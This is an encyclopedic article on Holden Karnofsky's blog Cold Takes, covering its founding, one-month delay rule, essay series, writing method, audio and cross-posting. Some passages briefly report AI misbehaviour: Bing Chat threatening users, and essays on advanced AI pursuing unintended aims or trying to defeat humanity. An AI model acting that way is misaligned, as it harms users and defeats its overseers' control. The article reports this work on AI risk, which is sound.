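# Cold Takes: the founding, format and publishing history of Holden Karnofsky's blog

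## What is Cold Takes, and why did Karnofsky start it?

Cold Takes is a free blog and email newsletter that Holden Karnofsky launched on 13 July 2021. Its subjects include the far future, the history of human living standards, ethics, and how to decide what to believe. Its best-known work is the "most important century" series of 2021, which argues that advanced AI could make this century the most consequential for humanity.

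Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2007, he and Elie Hassenfeld, a coworker at a hedge fund, had founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. Work with two large donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, later grew into Open Philanthropy, which could take on riskier, less proven causes. By the summer of 2021 it had recommended more than $1 billion in grants, according to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Alexander Berger, who had just become co-CEO, ran the work on global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky ran the "longtermist" side, which judges a grant by its effect on the whole of the future.

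Both organisations belong to effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the community around it. Copies of Cold Takes posts appeared on the EA Forum, which is that community's main public discussion site, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site on reasoning and AI and has its own moderators. The Alignment Forum, which is linked to LessWrong, is for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and only approved members can post there.

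### The launch

Karnofsky published two posts on the first day. *First Post* (2021) introduced the blog and its plans. "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild" began the "most important century" series by arguing that anyone who expects humans to spread across the galaxy, even 100,000 years from now, must also think that people alive today are among the galaxy's earliest intelligent life. He had mapped out the series before the blog opened, in *"Most important century" series: roadmap* (2021), dated 30 June.

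He also announced the blog on the EA Forum, where he said many of the posts were meant for readers interested in "EA-ish topics" who did not necessarily have any background in them. He asked forum members to share posts with such readers. Companion pieces that assumed more familiarity with effective altruism would appear only on the Forum.

Karnofsky planned to start the blog with five themes. The first was futurism, by which he meant the next 10,000 years and more, and what anyone can say or do about them now. The second, "quantitative macrohistory", covered trends in quality of life and the pace of innovation over the last 250 to 10,000 years. The third, applied epistemology, was about how to form beliefs on important questions without time to digest even 1% of the relevant arguments. The fourth, applied ethics, covered choices without clear moral rules, such as where to donate or what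 job to take. The last was links he felt like sharing, often quite old.

On the original *About* page (2021), Karnofsky called a general theme of the blog "avant-garde effective altruism" and explained the phrase through jazz. He compared giving to effective global health charities to Louis Armstrong, because everyone respects it and most people start there. Just as people who are obsessed with jazz also tend to like things that barely sound like music to anyone else, lifelong effective altruists end up in causes that few people associate with doing good. He told 80,000 Hours that he had begun with bed nets against malaria, kept asking whether he could do even better, and moved on to animals in factory farms, people not yet born, and "digital people", conscious beings that would exist as software. He wanted to bring others along the same route, which is presumably why he aimed the blog at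 newcomers despite its odd subjects.

### The name and the one-month rule

A "hot take" is a quick opinion on the news of the day. Karnofsky said he reversed the phrase because he wrote most posts at least a month before they went up, sometimes much longer, and tried to post things that were still worth posting after the delay. This filtered out posts that were interesting only in the week he wrote them. He welcomed readers to a blog "where it's always fine to read the post later".

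In GiveWell's early days, Karnofsky would write a post in an hour and publish it. He told 80,000 Hours that this had been fun but not really a good idea. He expected Cold Takes to be closer to that approach than anything else he had done in a long time, but not a full return to it.

One EA Forum reader asked whether commenters should keep to the forum's normal habits or write their comments a month ahead too, and post them only if they still seemed worth Karnofsky's time. The reader called the question serious, if slightly glib. Karnofsky answered that nobody needed to follow any unusual norms, because the "cold" nature of the blog came from his own style and schedule and he was not asking it of others. This makes the rule sound more like a description of how a busy man wrote than a doctrine. He was running a large grantmaker and did much of the first series on personal time, so he could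 hardly have kept pace with the news anyway.

The delay did suit Karnofsky's way of looking at things. *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, published on 5 August 2021, replies to people who reacted with roughly "call me in a few thousand years" to "This Can't Go On", his essay arguing that the current level of economic growth cannot last another 10,000 years. Karnofsky wrote that he tries to imagine himself as an observer billions of years old, to whom a growth rate that has held for several lifetimes has only just started. He gave two main reasons. Far more people (and other beings whose welfare counts) will probably live over the coming billions of years than in the next few generations, so whatever affects them matters more. The last few hundred years also look so strange against the whole of history that a very old observer would be readier to expect further strangeness. This view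 led him to ask whether anything in the news is important in the grand scheme of things and, if not, what could be.

Karnofsky lists this as one of the blog's central attitudes on its current *About (+highlights)* page. Someone who reads the news in that spirit loses little by waiting a month. The connection to the one-month rule is an inference, since the post never mentions the rule and may itself have been an exception to it. "This Can't Go On" had appeared only two days earlier, so either Karnofsky wrote the reply quickly or the "common reaction" came from people who had seen the essay in draft.

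### Posts that could not wait

The front-page archive of Cold Takes holds just over a hundred posts, and four of them stand out as responses to current events. This is consistent with Karnofsky's description of the blog, which only ever referred to "most" posts.

The first came on 12 August 2021, a month after the launch, when the Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading. Understanding of it was changing almost daily, as Meyer (2021) wrote in Fortune the week before. In *A few quick links re: COVID-19/Delta* Karnofsky gathered sources on the current risk and how much vaccines helped. One of them, the microCOVID Project, put Delta at about 1.5 times as contagious per hour of exposure, and estimated that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines cut the risk of infection by 83%, down from 90%. Readers were deciding that week whether to travel or see friends, and figures like these would soon be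 out of date. He left policy arguments to other blogs. Even in this post, he preferred an overview from 13 July to the same writer's more recent update.

On 6 December he did argue about policy, in *Candidate for "highest-stakes question of the next several months" (rare hot take)*, a post about the Omicron variant and the FDA, the US drug regulator. Each year's flu shot is approved without new studies of immune response, but Omicron boosters looked likely to need tests on hundreds of subjects, in a process that would take more than three months, including manufacturing. Karnofsky thought that approving them like flu shots was the most promising single way to avoid a repeat of early 2020, and he urged any reader who could help bring that about to drop other work and do so. He admitted that Omicron might turn out mild, and that manufacturing might cause the delay whatever the regulator did.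 He called the post a "snap take" because he could not write it up thoroughly and still publish it quickly. Following the one-month rule would have defeated the purpose, since the decision might have been made before the post appeared.

That post led to the next exception. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had written a great deal about COVID-19, told Karnofsky by email that boosters were the wrong thing to push for, since even immediate approval would come too late for what he saw as the likely last wave. Karnofsky had heard predictions of a final wave before and doubted this one, so he offered a bet. The two published the terms on 22 December in *Bet with Zvi about Omicron*. If at least 75% of US cases between 1 January 2022 and 28 February 2023 fell in the first two months, Karnofsky would pay $40. Otherwise Mowshowitz would pay $60. Mowshowitz gave his scenario a 70% chance and Karnofsky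 gave it 50%, so at these stakes each man expected to come out $10 ahead:

$$0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 60 = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 60 - 0.5 \times 40 = 10$$

The money mattered little to Karnofsky, who called the bet "completely insane" on his side, given how much more Mowshowitz knew. He wanted readers to notice that, if Mowshowitz was right, the next two and a half months would be far more dangerous than any time afterwards. Waiting a month would have used up a good part of that period. He also corrected his earlier post. Sixteen days after it, he no longer saw any chance that Omicron boosters would be approved soon, though he still thought they should have been approved already.

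The last of the four, *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023), has a weaker claim to urgency. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine in early February 2023, and the following week Willison (2023), in *Bing*, wrote about its strange behaviour. The chatbot had threatened users and told one that it loved him. Karnofsky responded on 28 February, relying on tweets and articles because he had no access to the chatbot. He did not think Bing Chat posed a risk of global catastrophe, but it illustrated his long-standing point that companies were racing to build systems they did not understand. Readers had no decision to make by a certain date, but the example was topical and would perhaps date quickly, since Karnofsky expected the chatbot to become less weird.

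Karnofsky made exceptions to the rule for ordinary posts too. He published reader reactions to his essay "Where's Today's Beethoven?" three weeks after the essay, so he could hardly have written that post a month ahead.

### His reasons for writing

Karnofsky stated his aim most directly on the Cold Takes page for the "most important century" series. He thought the thesis likely enough that the world "urgently needs more attention on it", and he hoped his writing would either win that attention or give him more chances to face criticism and change his mind. In the EA Forum version, *The Most Important Century*, he wrote that attention was lacking particularly from people whose goal is to make the world better. His rule of waiting a month seems slightly at odds with this urgency, though his thesis concerned decades.

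In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, a New York Times podcast from October 2021, Karnofsky described the blog as part of an effort to get his own thoughts straight. He had been taking on more views that mattered to Open Philanthropy's work and that few people shared. If he was wrong, he wanted it to be easy for someone to show him how.

In the August conversation with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was making very large decisions on the belief that this could be the most important century. The reasoning had been scattered across conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs, where sceptics couldn't examine it, so the team wrote long technical reports on questions such as how much computation it takes to match a human brain and whether AI could drive explosive economic growth. An interested layperson would find the reports hard to follow, and nobody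 had put the pieces together in one place. Karnofsky said that this was "driving me crazy", and that he had written the series to fill the gap.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the series was also a way of finding people to fund, and Karnofsky partly agreed. He would not call it the most strategic thing in the world, but he agreed that his team was limited largely by how few people saw the world as it did. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that money was no longer the main constraint on longtermist grantmaking. A series that spread the team's view could increase the number of people worth funding. The interview was friendly (Wiblin disclosed that Open Philanthropy was among the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours), but Karnofsky gave Klein much the same account two months later.

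It is less clear how far the blog was part of Karnofsky's job. He wrote on the About page that all opinions were his own, but a columnist for Common Dreams (2021), discussing one of his posts that October, treated thinking about the very long term as part of his role at a foundation. The timing also suggests a link. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted a second CEO partly so he could focus on longtermism, which he related to his growing confidence in the "most important century" idea, but he did not say that the new arrangement gave him time to blog.

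These statements all concern the AI series, one of several he had planned. He gave a similar reason for his posts on ethics: effective altruists had an ambitious idea of how widely to extend moral concern, and nobody had set it out in one place. He also posted links, a habit that began with a private email list. For years he had sent the list things he liked, partly to keep a record of them. He warned future subscribers that some links would be about sports.

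## What did the blog publish, and how were the posts made?

Cold Takes consists mostly of long essays, most of them in series. The blog's archive gives a reading time for every post, usually 10 to 25 minutes for these essays. "Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad", from October 2021, takes 17 minutes, and the longest post, "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?", takes 39.

Karnofsky published shorter, self-contained pieces in between. "Does X cause Y? An in-depth evidence review" (9 minutes) describes his detailed study of the academic literature on a question whose X and Y he could no longer remember. On the blog's highlights page, he noted that the piece was probably correct for most pairs anyone might research. "Investigating musical genius by listening to the Beach Boys a lot" (5 minutes) is about his attempt to hear what critics hear in the band's 1966 album *Pet Sounds*.

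The shortest posts were often Cold Links, which Karnofsky described as links "so old you can't believe I'm posting them now". The first, "Give Sports a Chance", was for people who hate sports and takes four minutes to read. A later one on basketball takes one minute. Karnofsky did not tweet, so he used a three-minute Cold Links post in December 2021 to reply to tweets from the previous month, in which Ezra Klein had commented on one of his essays and Will Buckner had criticised another.

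He also wrote follow-ups for readers who had objected or asked for more. The one on reactions to "Where's Today's Beethoven?" takes 12 minutes, about half as long as the essay does. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the one guest post, "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (18 minutes). It explained how advanced AI systems could end up pursuing aims their makers never intended.

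### The five planned series

In "First Post" on Cold Takes, Karnofsky listed five series he was planning. He seems to have started all of them within seven months but did not finish them all.

| Planned in July 2021 | What appeared | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most important century" | Eleven posts and Cotra's guest post, July to September 2021, plus supplements | Yes |
| "Has the world improved over time?" | "Has Life Gotten Better?", eight posts, October and November 2021 | Yes |
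| "Searching for Atlantis" | Apparently "Where's Today's Beethoven?" and its follow-ups, January and February 2022 | Largely: he answered the main question |
| Applied epistemology | "Minimal-trust investigations" and "Bayesian Mindset", November and December 2021 | In part |
| Utilitarian ethics | "Future-proof ethics", a short follow-up and two dialogues, February and March 2022 | No |

Karnofsky began *Has Life Gotten Better?* by complaining that books and websites that show life improving mostly start their charts in 1800 or later. He checked 73 figures in *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker's book on progress, and found six that began before 1700. He wanted a chart of average quality of life since the dawn of humanity, so he drew one. In his chart, life gets worse when farming begins, follows an unclear course for thousands of years and improves rapidly after the industrial revolution.

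Karnofsky based the chart mainly on world income per person, then gave the time before farming a bonus equivalent to quadrupling its income, because he thought nomadic, egalitarian life had advantages. He admitted that the size of the bonus was somewhat arbitrary, and said he had made sure the period still scored well below today. The early part of the curve therefore mostly reflects his own judgement, and he called it a subjective guess. He published every post on the series' list.

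"Searching for Atlantis" is harder to trace, because no post of that name appeared. Karnofsky had planned to ask whether the world was now doing something wrong about innovation, compared with the past, or whether any slowdown was inevitable. "Atlantis" stood for a lost advanced civilisation. The plan probably became the series "Where's Today's Beethoven?", which answers the same question. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, he summarised the series' observation that the most admired figures in art and science come disproportionately from long ago, even though far more people now have the education to compete with them. He explained this by comparing ideas to a mine, where people take the easy ones first. On this view, the slowdown is natural and doesn't mean that the world has lost something it could recover.

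Readers then partly changed his mind about that explanation. In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky said he had undersold the possibility that critics have bad taste or favour the past. Other readers suggested that critics cannot keep up with so much new work. He accepted this as part of the answer but objected that, if 100 times as many people make music, the best of it should win more acclaim than the best of the past, and it does not. He came to think there might be no stagnation in art to explain, but his view of science and technology stayed the same.

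He had promised to cover three topics in epistemology: explicit Bayesian reasoning (writing down probabilities and values when making a decision), the balance between thinking for oneself and trusting experts, and how far to doubt one's own beliefs. "Bayesian Mindset" (29 minutes) covered the first. "Minimal-trust investigations" (16 minutes) covered the second, using a case from GiveWell. Trials had shown that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria, but when he read the original studies, he found that some researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets. Charities handing out nets did nothing like that, so GiveWell had to investigate modern usage separately. The case for nets held up, but with more doubts. No title in the archive suggests a post devoted to the third topic.

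The ethics series stopped before its second half. In *Future-proof ethics* (19 minutes), Karnofsky looked for moral views that people would still approve of after much more moral progress. His candidate was a simple system that seeks the greatest good for the greatest number and counts every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. He promised a series of dialogues, a summary of the system's biggest weaknesses and a discussion of how to compromise with common sense. He published much of the detailed philosophy only on the EA Forum.

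The dialogues are between "Utilitarian Holden" and "Non-Utilitarian Holden". In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics* (20 minutes), the utilitarian argues that enough days at the beach can outweigh a person's death. People readily drive a few miles to the beach despite about a 1 in 100 million risk of a fatal accident, so a day there must be worth more to them than removing that risk. He then says one certain beach day is worth as much as a 1 in 100 million chance of giving 100 million people a day each. Since both sides of the comparison have the same probability, he cancels it and concludes that 100 million beach days outweigh one early death.

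Karnofsky said at the end that the next couple of dialogues would continue to defend such views and that stronger objections would come later. Only one more appeared, *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* (18 minutes), on 29 March 2022. He closed it by saying that he found the utilitarian "compelling, but not wholly convincing" and would argue at some point that the ideals behind the series were probably unattainable. He never published that argument on the blog, or the promised pieces on weaknesses and compromise, so the series is more one-sided than he intended.

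Meanwhile, Karnofsky wrote several pieces he had not planned, including a three-part series on why descriptions of utopia tend to put people off and two posts on "wicked problems", meaning problems so vaguely defined that nobody can say what would count as solving them. "Minimal-trust investigations" had led to a post on his working methods, which in turn led to the two on wicked problems. *The Wicked Problem Experience* (12 minutes) recounts his struggle in 2007 to explain what GiveWell's recommendations meant. He could not defend the claim "These charities save the most lives per dollar", and an honest list of every arbitrary choice behind the ranking left him wondering why anyone would want it. *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* (20 minutes) then gives advice on working through such problems, and its vices include laziness and impatience.

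### How the "most important century" series fits together

In his roadmap, Karnofsky sorted the instalments into four groups. The first covered how unusual our era is, the second how progress could speed up, the third when AI might bring this about, and the fourth what to do. Each post ended with a link to the next. Cotra's guest post belongs to the second group, although it came out on 21 September 2021, six days after the final instalment. Two days later Karnofsky published a summary, "The Most Important Century (in a nutshell)" (9 minutes).

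Karnofsky's thesis in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* starts from a feedback loop. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. In his illustration, eight people start with food for eight and have one idea each. Every idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5, so it grows to $8 \times 1.5^8 \approx 205$, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could automate scientific and technological research would restore it, because resources could then buy more AI and so more ideas. Karnofsky thought people would probably develop such AI this century, and that the resulting explosion in productivity could lead to a stable civilisation lasting billions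 of years across the galaxy. Digital people might run it, or AI systems with aims incompatible with ours might. He thought it could turn out very well or very badly, and that people living now had the last chance to influence the outcome.

Karnofsky followed the main argument with six supplements. Two of them, from October and November 2021, have "Weak point" in their titles. According to his roadmap, he acknowledged in the first (4 minutes) that he could have said more about how complete automation has to be before the consequences follow, and in the second (11 minutes) that he could have said more about "lock-in", the idea that AI could fix the long-run future in place. Each also added a little to the argument. Another supplement, for sceptics, explained how he used "biological anchors", a method that forecasts AI by comparing the computing power people can afford with what brains and evolution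 have used.

Karnofsky claimed little or no originality, and called the posts "often effectively summaries of longer analyses by others". He drew mainly on reports by Cotra and Tom Davidson at Open Philanthropy, and also on work by their colleagues Nick Beckstead, Joe Carlsmith and David Roodman. He based his forecasts mainly on Cotra's biological anchors report. According to the roadmap, outside experts had reviewed most of the key reports, but he admitted that no established field of experts existed to confirm or reject their conclusions. The series adds little independent support for this research because most of the research came from his own organisation.

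### The sequel and the turn to AI

The first series ended with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action. Karnofsky advised readers who agreed with him not to rush into doing something, because many actions could make matters worse. In September 2022 he announced a sequel with the working title "The Most Important Century II: So What Do We Do?" He said he had drafts on AI coming, and ten posts followed.

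| Date | Post | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2022 | Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity? | 39 |
| 8 December | AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure | 23 |
| 15 December | High-level hopes for AI alignment | 23 |
| 22 December | Racing through a minefield: the AI deployment problem | 16 |
| 5 January 2023 | Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment): an overview | 25 |
| 13 January | How we could stumble into AI catastrophe | 36 |
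| 25 January | Spreading messages to help with the most important century | 21 |
| 10 February | Jobs that can help with the most important century | 36 |
| 20 February | What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century | 13 |
| 24 February | How major governments can help with the most important century | 6 |

They are almost certainly the sequel, though none of them uses the working title. The first six cover the dangers and possible ways through them, and the last four answer "So what do we do?" for different kinds of people. Karnofsky's EA Forum profile has a collection called "Implications of Most Important Century", which may be the name he settled on.

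In October 2021, Cold Takes carried posts on hunter-gatherers, sports and living standards since the industrial revolution, as well as AI. The last essay unrelated to AI was "Nonprofit Boards are Weird", in June 2022, and every post from 29 November 2022 onwards was about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, but Karnofsky had been drafting the sequel since at least September, so its release can't explain the change.

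### From a first guess to a draft

In *Learning By Writing* (February 2022), Karnofsky described his method in eight steps, using "Has Life Gotten Better?" as the example. He organised his learning around writing and read only to improve what he was writing.

Karnofsky first picked a claim that might be true and would be important if it were, in this case that human life has got steadily better throughout history. He then read a little, usually the one to three most prominent pieces for or against the claim. Here he read the relevant parts of two of Pinker's books and looked for critics, most of whom disputed what Pinker had written about violence among hunter-gatherers.

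The unusual third step was to write down an opinion and defend it aggressively, long before he felt qualified to have one. In his first version, he argued that life had improved all along and that hunter-gatherers were very violent. In the fourth step, he attacked his own case, noting that all his charts came from books that might be biased and that even if hunter-gatherers were violent, other parts of their lives might have been good. He thought writing early helped because it showed him which points could change his conclusion. Without that, he could have gone on reading forever.

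He then chose one of those points to research (step five) and revised his claim or switched sides (step six). In this case he switched sides and tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had got important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, and that farming had ruined them. He later decided both versions were wrong. Step seven was to repeat the writing, criticism and reading. After several rounds he concluded that gender relations before farming were probably far from equal. He also concluded that violence was high among early humans and probably got worse after farming began, before eventually declining.

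As a last step, Karnofsky asked other people to criticize his argument, but only once he could no longer easily find problems with it himself. He asked people he knew first, then experts and the public. Publishing was part of this process, since he considered a post finished when he could not easily find more problems in it. He later found that he had underestimated past populations in the main chart of "Has Life Gotten Better?". He corrected the error, moved the starting point from 3 million to 300,000 years ago and explained the change in a footnote.

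In "Useful Vices for Wicked Problems", Karnofsky wrote that a 15-page draft often took him four hours of failing to write the first paragraph, an hour to write it, another hour of getting stuck, an hour for the rest of the page and four hours for the other 14 pages. He recommended working from a complete outline and changing it whenever the argument failed. He saw early deadlines mainly as a way to arrive at a better one. Cotra suggested writing the shortest version of a difficult point immediately, since a "to do" note can hide a hole in the argument.

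### Test readers and the survey

Karnofsky found it hard to tell what would confuse the newcomers he was writing for. For the "most important century" series, his sister Daliya Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei and Elie Hassenfeld read the earliest and least readable drafts. He also thanked ten "beta readers", including his co-CEO Alexander Berger. Amodei is president and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Karnofsky said he had often mentioned this conflict of interest when discussing related topics on the blog.

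In *Beta Readers are Great*, Karnofsky wrote that friends and colleagues might not be honest enough as test readers, or similar enough to the readers he wanted. Friends of friends worked for a while, but he was writing a lot of posts and they did not keep it up. He also paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some of their feedback was good, but most of the workers had no interest in his "weird topics" and rushed through the reading and the comments.

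On 6 January 2022, in *Seeking beta readers*, Karnofsky asked his own audience to review drafts. Volunteers would get early drafts, about a week to read them and a feedback form to fill in. He joked that they might occasionally see "exclusive content", meaning a draft he decided not to publish. Eight months later he called these readers one of his favourite things about having started Cold Takes. They were interested in the topics, did not know him, and would admit when a passage had thoroughly confused them. He thanked by name 25 who had each sent at least three thoughtful reviews and agreed to be listed. Beta readers could tell him where an explanation failed, but because they had chosen to read Cold Takes, they could not tell him much about people who would never have opened it.

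Karnofsky surveyed his wider audience on 18 March 2022, nine days after announcing that posts would slow down. *Cold Takes reader survey* linked to a form that took about ten minutes, with questions about readers and what he should write more or less of. He warned that he would generally write what he felt like writing, even if readers had asked for less of it, though knowing their preferences would somewhat influence what he felt like writing. No post in the archive reports the results, and he does not seem to have published them elsewhere.

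## How did the posts reach readers?

Readers could visit Cold Takes or subscribe for free to get its posts by email. Longterm Wiki's entry on the blog includes a copy of the front page from March 2026, which still had a "Subscribe (free)" button more than two years after the latest post.

Karnofsky ended some of the lighter posts, such as "Cold Links: misc", with the line "For email filter: florpschmop". Presumably he included the nonsense word so that subscribers who wanted only the essays could filter out emails containing it.

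Karnofsky seems to have looked after the site himself. When an EA Forum reader said the grey sign-up button looked disabled, he agreed that it wasn't ideal but said he hadn't found a way to give it different colours in light and dark mode. In "First Post", he said that his highlights page would link to the pieces with the most "likes", and that only he could use the "like" button. Readers could send him links and book suggestions through a form, and he published at least one of them.

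Karnofsky does not seem to have published figures for subscribers, site visits or podcast downloads, so any estimate of the blog's readership has to rely on indirect evidence, such as votes and comments on other sites.

### Comments without a comments section

Karnofsky said at the launch that he would not host comments. He would copy the longer pieces, and those most relevant to effective altruism, to the EA Forum, and link to the copies from the blog so that readers could discuss them there. Newcomers who wanted to reply in public therefore had to join a site for people who already knew the subject.

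Readers had nowhere to discuss the short posts until 3 November 2021, almost four months after the launch, when Karnofsky (2021) opened a single EA Forum thread, *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*. It was for posts that he neither copied to the Forum nor recorded as audio. He would generally leave one comment for each post, and readers could reply underneath. They could also temporarily use the thread to discuss a long essay, "Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny", while he struggled with the formatting of its Forum copy.

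The seven-minute post "What counts as death?" led to a serious argument in the thread. Karnofsky had suggested that a person is in one important sense replaced at every moment by someone very similar, so a machine that destroyed him and built an exact copy elsewhere would not really kill him. A reader, Martin Trouilloud, objected that anyone who expected to be vaporised and copied at the end of the week would be terrified, even if the process were painless. Karnofsky replied that he saw nothing important in an unbroken stream of experience, and that a future person with his personality and memories would not obviously lack anything he himself would have a moment later.

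Another reader asked how, on this view, anyone could deserve blame for a murder committed a moment earlier, since people surely can't be guilty of things done before they existed. Karnofsky rejected that principle. He thought holding people responsible for their past selves' actions was a useful rule for society, whatever the truth about personal identity. The post went up on 28 December 2021 and received a new comment as late as May 2022.

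### Audio and ebooks

Cold Takes described its podcast, Cold Takes Audio, as "amateur read-throughs" for people who prefer listening to reading. It was available on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and most other podcast apps. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Cold Takes Audio* lists 50 episodes, totaling about seventeen and a half hours. Karnofsky released 27 of them in 2021, 18 in 2022 and five in 2023.

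The episodes also happen to cover 50 posts, though not one each. "Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal" and its FAQ became three episodes, with the FAQ as an optional middle part. The episode "Stakeholder Management and Cost Disease" combines two posts. About half of the blog's posts have a recording, including every post that takes more than 13 minutes to read. The last episode came out on 20 February 2023, and the three posts after it were short.

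Karnofsky probably narrated the podcast himself. Its listings don't name a narrator, but a reader of his launch announcement thanked him for "recording the audio", and a companion podcast lists its creator as "Holden". Almost every episode came out on the same day as its post or a day or two earlier. Writing posts a month ahead would have given him time to record them before publication. TYPE III AUDIO, an outside service, also offered narrations of posts from Cold Takes and the EA Forum.

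The companion podcast was for people who preferred to wait for a whole series. Karnofsky said in *CT-Consolidated* that each episode would combine several posts on one theme. Only one episode appeared, *The "most important century" series (consolidated)*, which contains the full first series. He seems to have planned more, since he described a podcast with several episodes.

The first series was also the only one Karnofsky offered as an ebook. Cold Takes offered it as a printable PDF, a free ePub and a free Kindle file. Amazon also sold a Kindle edition for $0.99, which Karnofsky said was the lowest price it would let him set. He did not list a print edition, and there is no sign that he ever sold one. In the ePub, he moved Cotra's guest post from the end of the series to its logical place among the essays on AI. At least one reader finished the Kindle edition, then reviewed it on Goodreads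 and thanked him on the EA Forum.

Karnofsky did not make videos, although a Forum reader suggested them at the launch. The reader argued that long articles feel like work to many people, and that short videos like those of Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube, could reach people who would never find the Forum. The reader also thought the first essay would make a good video.

Aaron Gertler, who handled content at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that it would make more sense for an existing channel to make the videos than for Karnofsky to do it. Karnofsky would need extra staff and would have to spend a lot of time on work other than writing. Gertler added that good videos are much harder to produce than good writing, because more things have to go well and fewer people can edit video. About three weeks later, the writer for Rational Animations, one of the channels Gertler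 had named, said the channel was interested in adapting posts by Karnofsky and others.

### Copies on other sites

Karnofsky chose which posts to copy to the EA Forum, and he published some pieces only there. In March 2022, for example, he used the Forum to post a list of open questions about how to improve humanity's future. He gave blog readers only a link because the list was "less general-interest-oriented" than his usual posts.

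Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, copied the first series to the site with Karnofsky's permission. In a note above Karnofsky's roadmap, Ruby called the series possibly "the most compelling extant write-up" of the case that we live in an exceptionally important time. The plan was to post one essay every fourth day until LessWrong had caught up with the blog, then post each new one as it came out. Ruby also promised to add links to the roadmap as the essays were posted, but the roadmap still marks seven of the eleven as not yet posted or not yet published.

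Later copies on LessWrong were probably automatic. In March 2022 even "Programming note", a one-minute announcement about the blog's schedule, appeared there, and it is hard to see why anyone would have picked it out by hand. The times of later posts are stronger evidence. Karnofsky's list of LessWrong posts includes all twelve pieces that Cold Takes published from 29 November 2022 onwards, each dated the same day as the original. Every one went up at a multiple of ten minutes past the hour, such as 7:30, 7:50 or 6:20. If the minutes were random, the odds of that would be

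$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{12} = \text{one in a trillion}$$

Eight posts on the list did not come from the blog, and only one of them went up at a round time. The most likely explanation is that software checked the blog every ten minutes and copied anything new, although someone who always scheduled posts for round times would produce the same pattern.

These twelve copies attracted little attention. They received scores of 24 to 80 from readers' votes, and half drew three comments or fewer. By contrast, a post Karnofsky wrote for LessWrong in March 2023 about his technical disagreement with the AI researcher Nate Soares scored 265 and drew 43 comments. The blog posts were introductions for newcomers, so LessWrong's regular readers may have found little in them to argue about.

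It is less clear what appeared on the Alignment Forum. Karnofsky had an account there and answered technical comments. In one reply, collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he describes an AI agent that repeatedly thinks about what to do next and then does it, so that people could check each round of thinking before the AI acts on it. This is much more specialised than most Cold Takes posts and closer to his 2022 essays on "nearcasting", which means working through questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's.

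*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) applies this method to the question of when to build and use powerful AI if nobody knows how safe it is or how close competitors are to having their own. It divides the scenario into three phases. The essay never appeared on Cold Takes, but the blog covered the same problem for general readers in "Racing through a minefield" in December 2022. The nearcasting essays are therefore the most likely of his writings to have appeared on the Alignment Forum, though some blog posts may have appeared there too.

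### One essay in all its versions

"All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", the first essay of the first series, eventually appeared in every format Karnofsky used.

| Version | Date | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes and its newsletter | 13 July 2021 | No figures |
| Cold Takes Audio, 15 minutes | 13 July 2021 | No figures |
| EA Forum | 13 July 2021 | Score of about 220, 48 comments |
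| LessWrong | Probably late August or September 2021 | Score of 138 and 40 comments about a year later |
| Consolidated audio, PDF, ePub and Kindle | After the series ended | No figures |

In the blog version of *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky told readers where to find the audio. His EA Forum copy (Karnofsky, 2021) linked to both the blog and the recording. He posted it at 16:57 and announced the blog on the Forum 17 minutes later. Forum readers gave far more votes to the essay than to the announcement, which scored 85.

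The LessWrong copy, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, referred readers to the series roadmap for more. The copy's date is estimated from the LessWrong roadmap, in which the blog's 24 August essay is already published and the 31 August essay is still to come. Ruby therefore probably copied the text between those dates and began posting the essays soon afterwards.

The scores do not measure how many people read the essay, because many readers don't vote and, on both sites, votes from established members can count for more than votes from new ones. The essay started a discussion, with 88 comments, in two communities where many people already knew Karnofsky's work. The newcomers he was writing for were more likely to come across it through the blog, the newsletter or the podcast, and there are no audience figures for those versions.

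### Links and interviews

Scott Alexander told readers of his popular blog, Astral Codex Ten, about Cold Takes on 23 July 2021, ten days after Cold Takes opened. In item 19 of *Links For July*, he called hearing from Karnofsky "always a privilege", and one usually reserved for people at effective altruism organisations or conferences. An index of the Astral Codex Ten archive lists only one other mention of Cold Takes, on 22 March 2022, in a passage on the decline of genius that reproduced a chart from "Where's Today's Beethoven?".

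Karnofsky's August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours covered every part of the first series. According to the episode's introduction, he hoped the series would encourage more people to join his efforts to shape humanity's future. He later returned for an episode about careers and talked about upcoming topics on Cold Takes. Many listeners probably knew the ideas already, since they had chosen a podcast about the world's most pressing problems.

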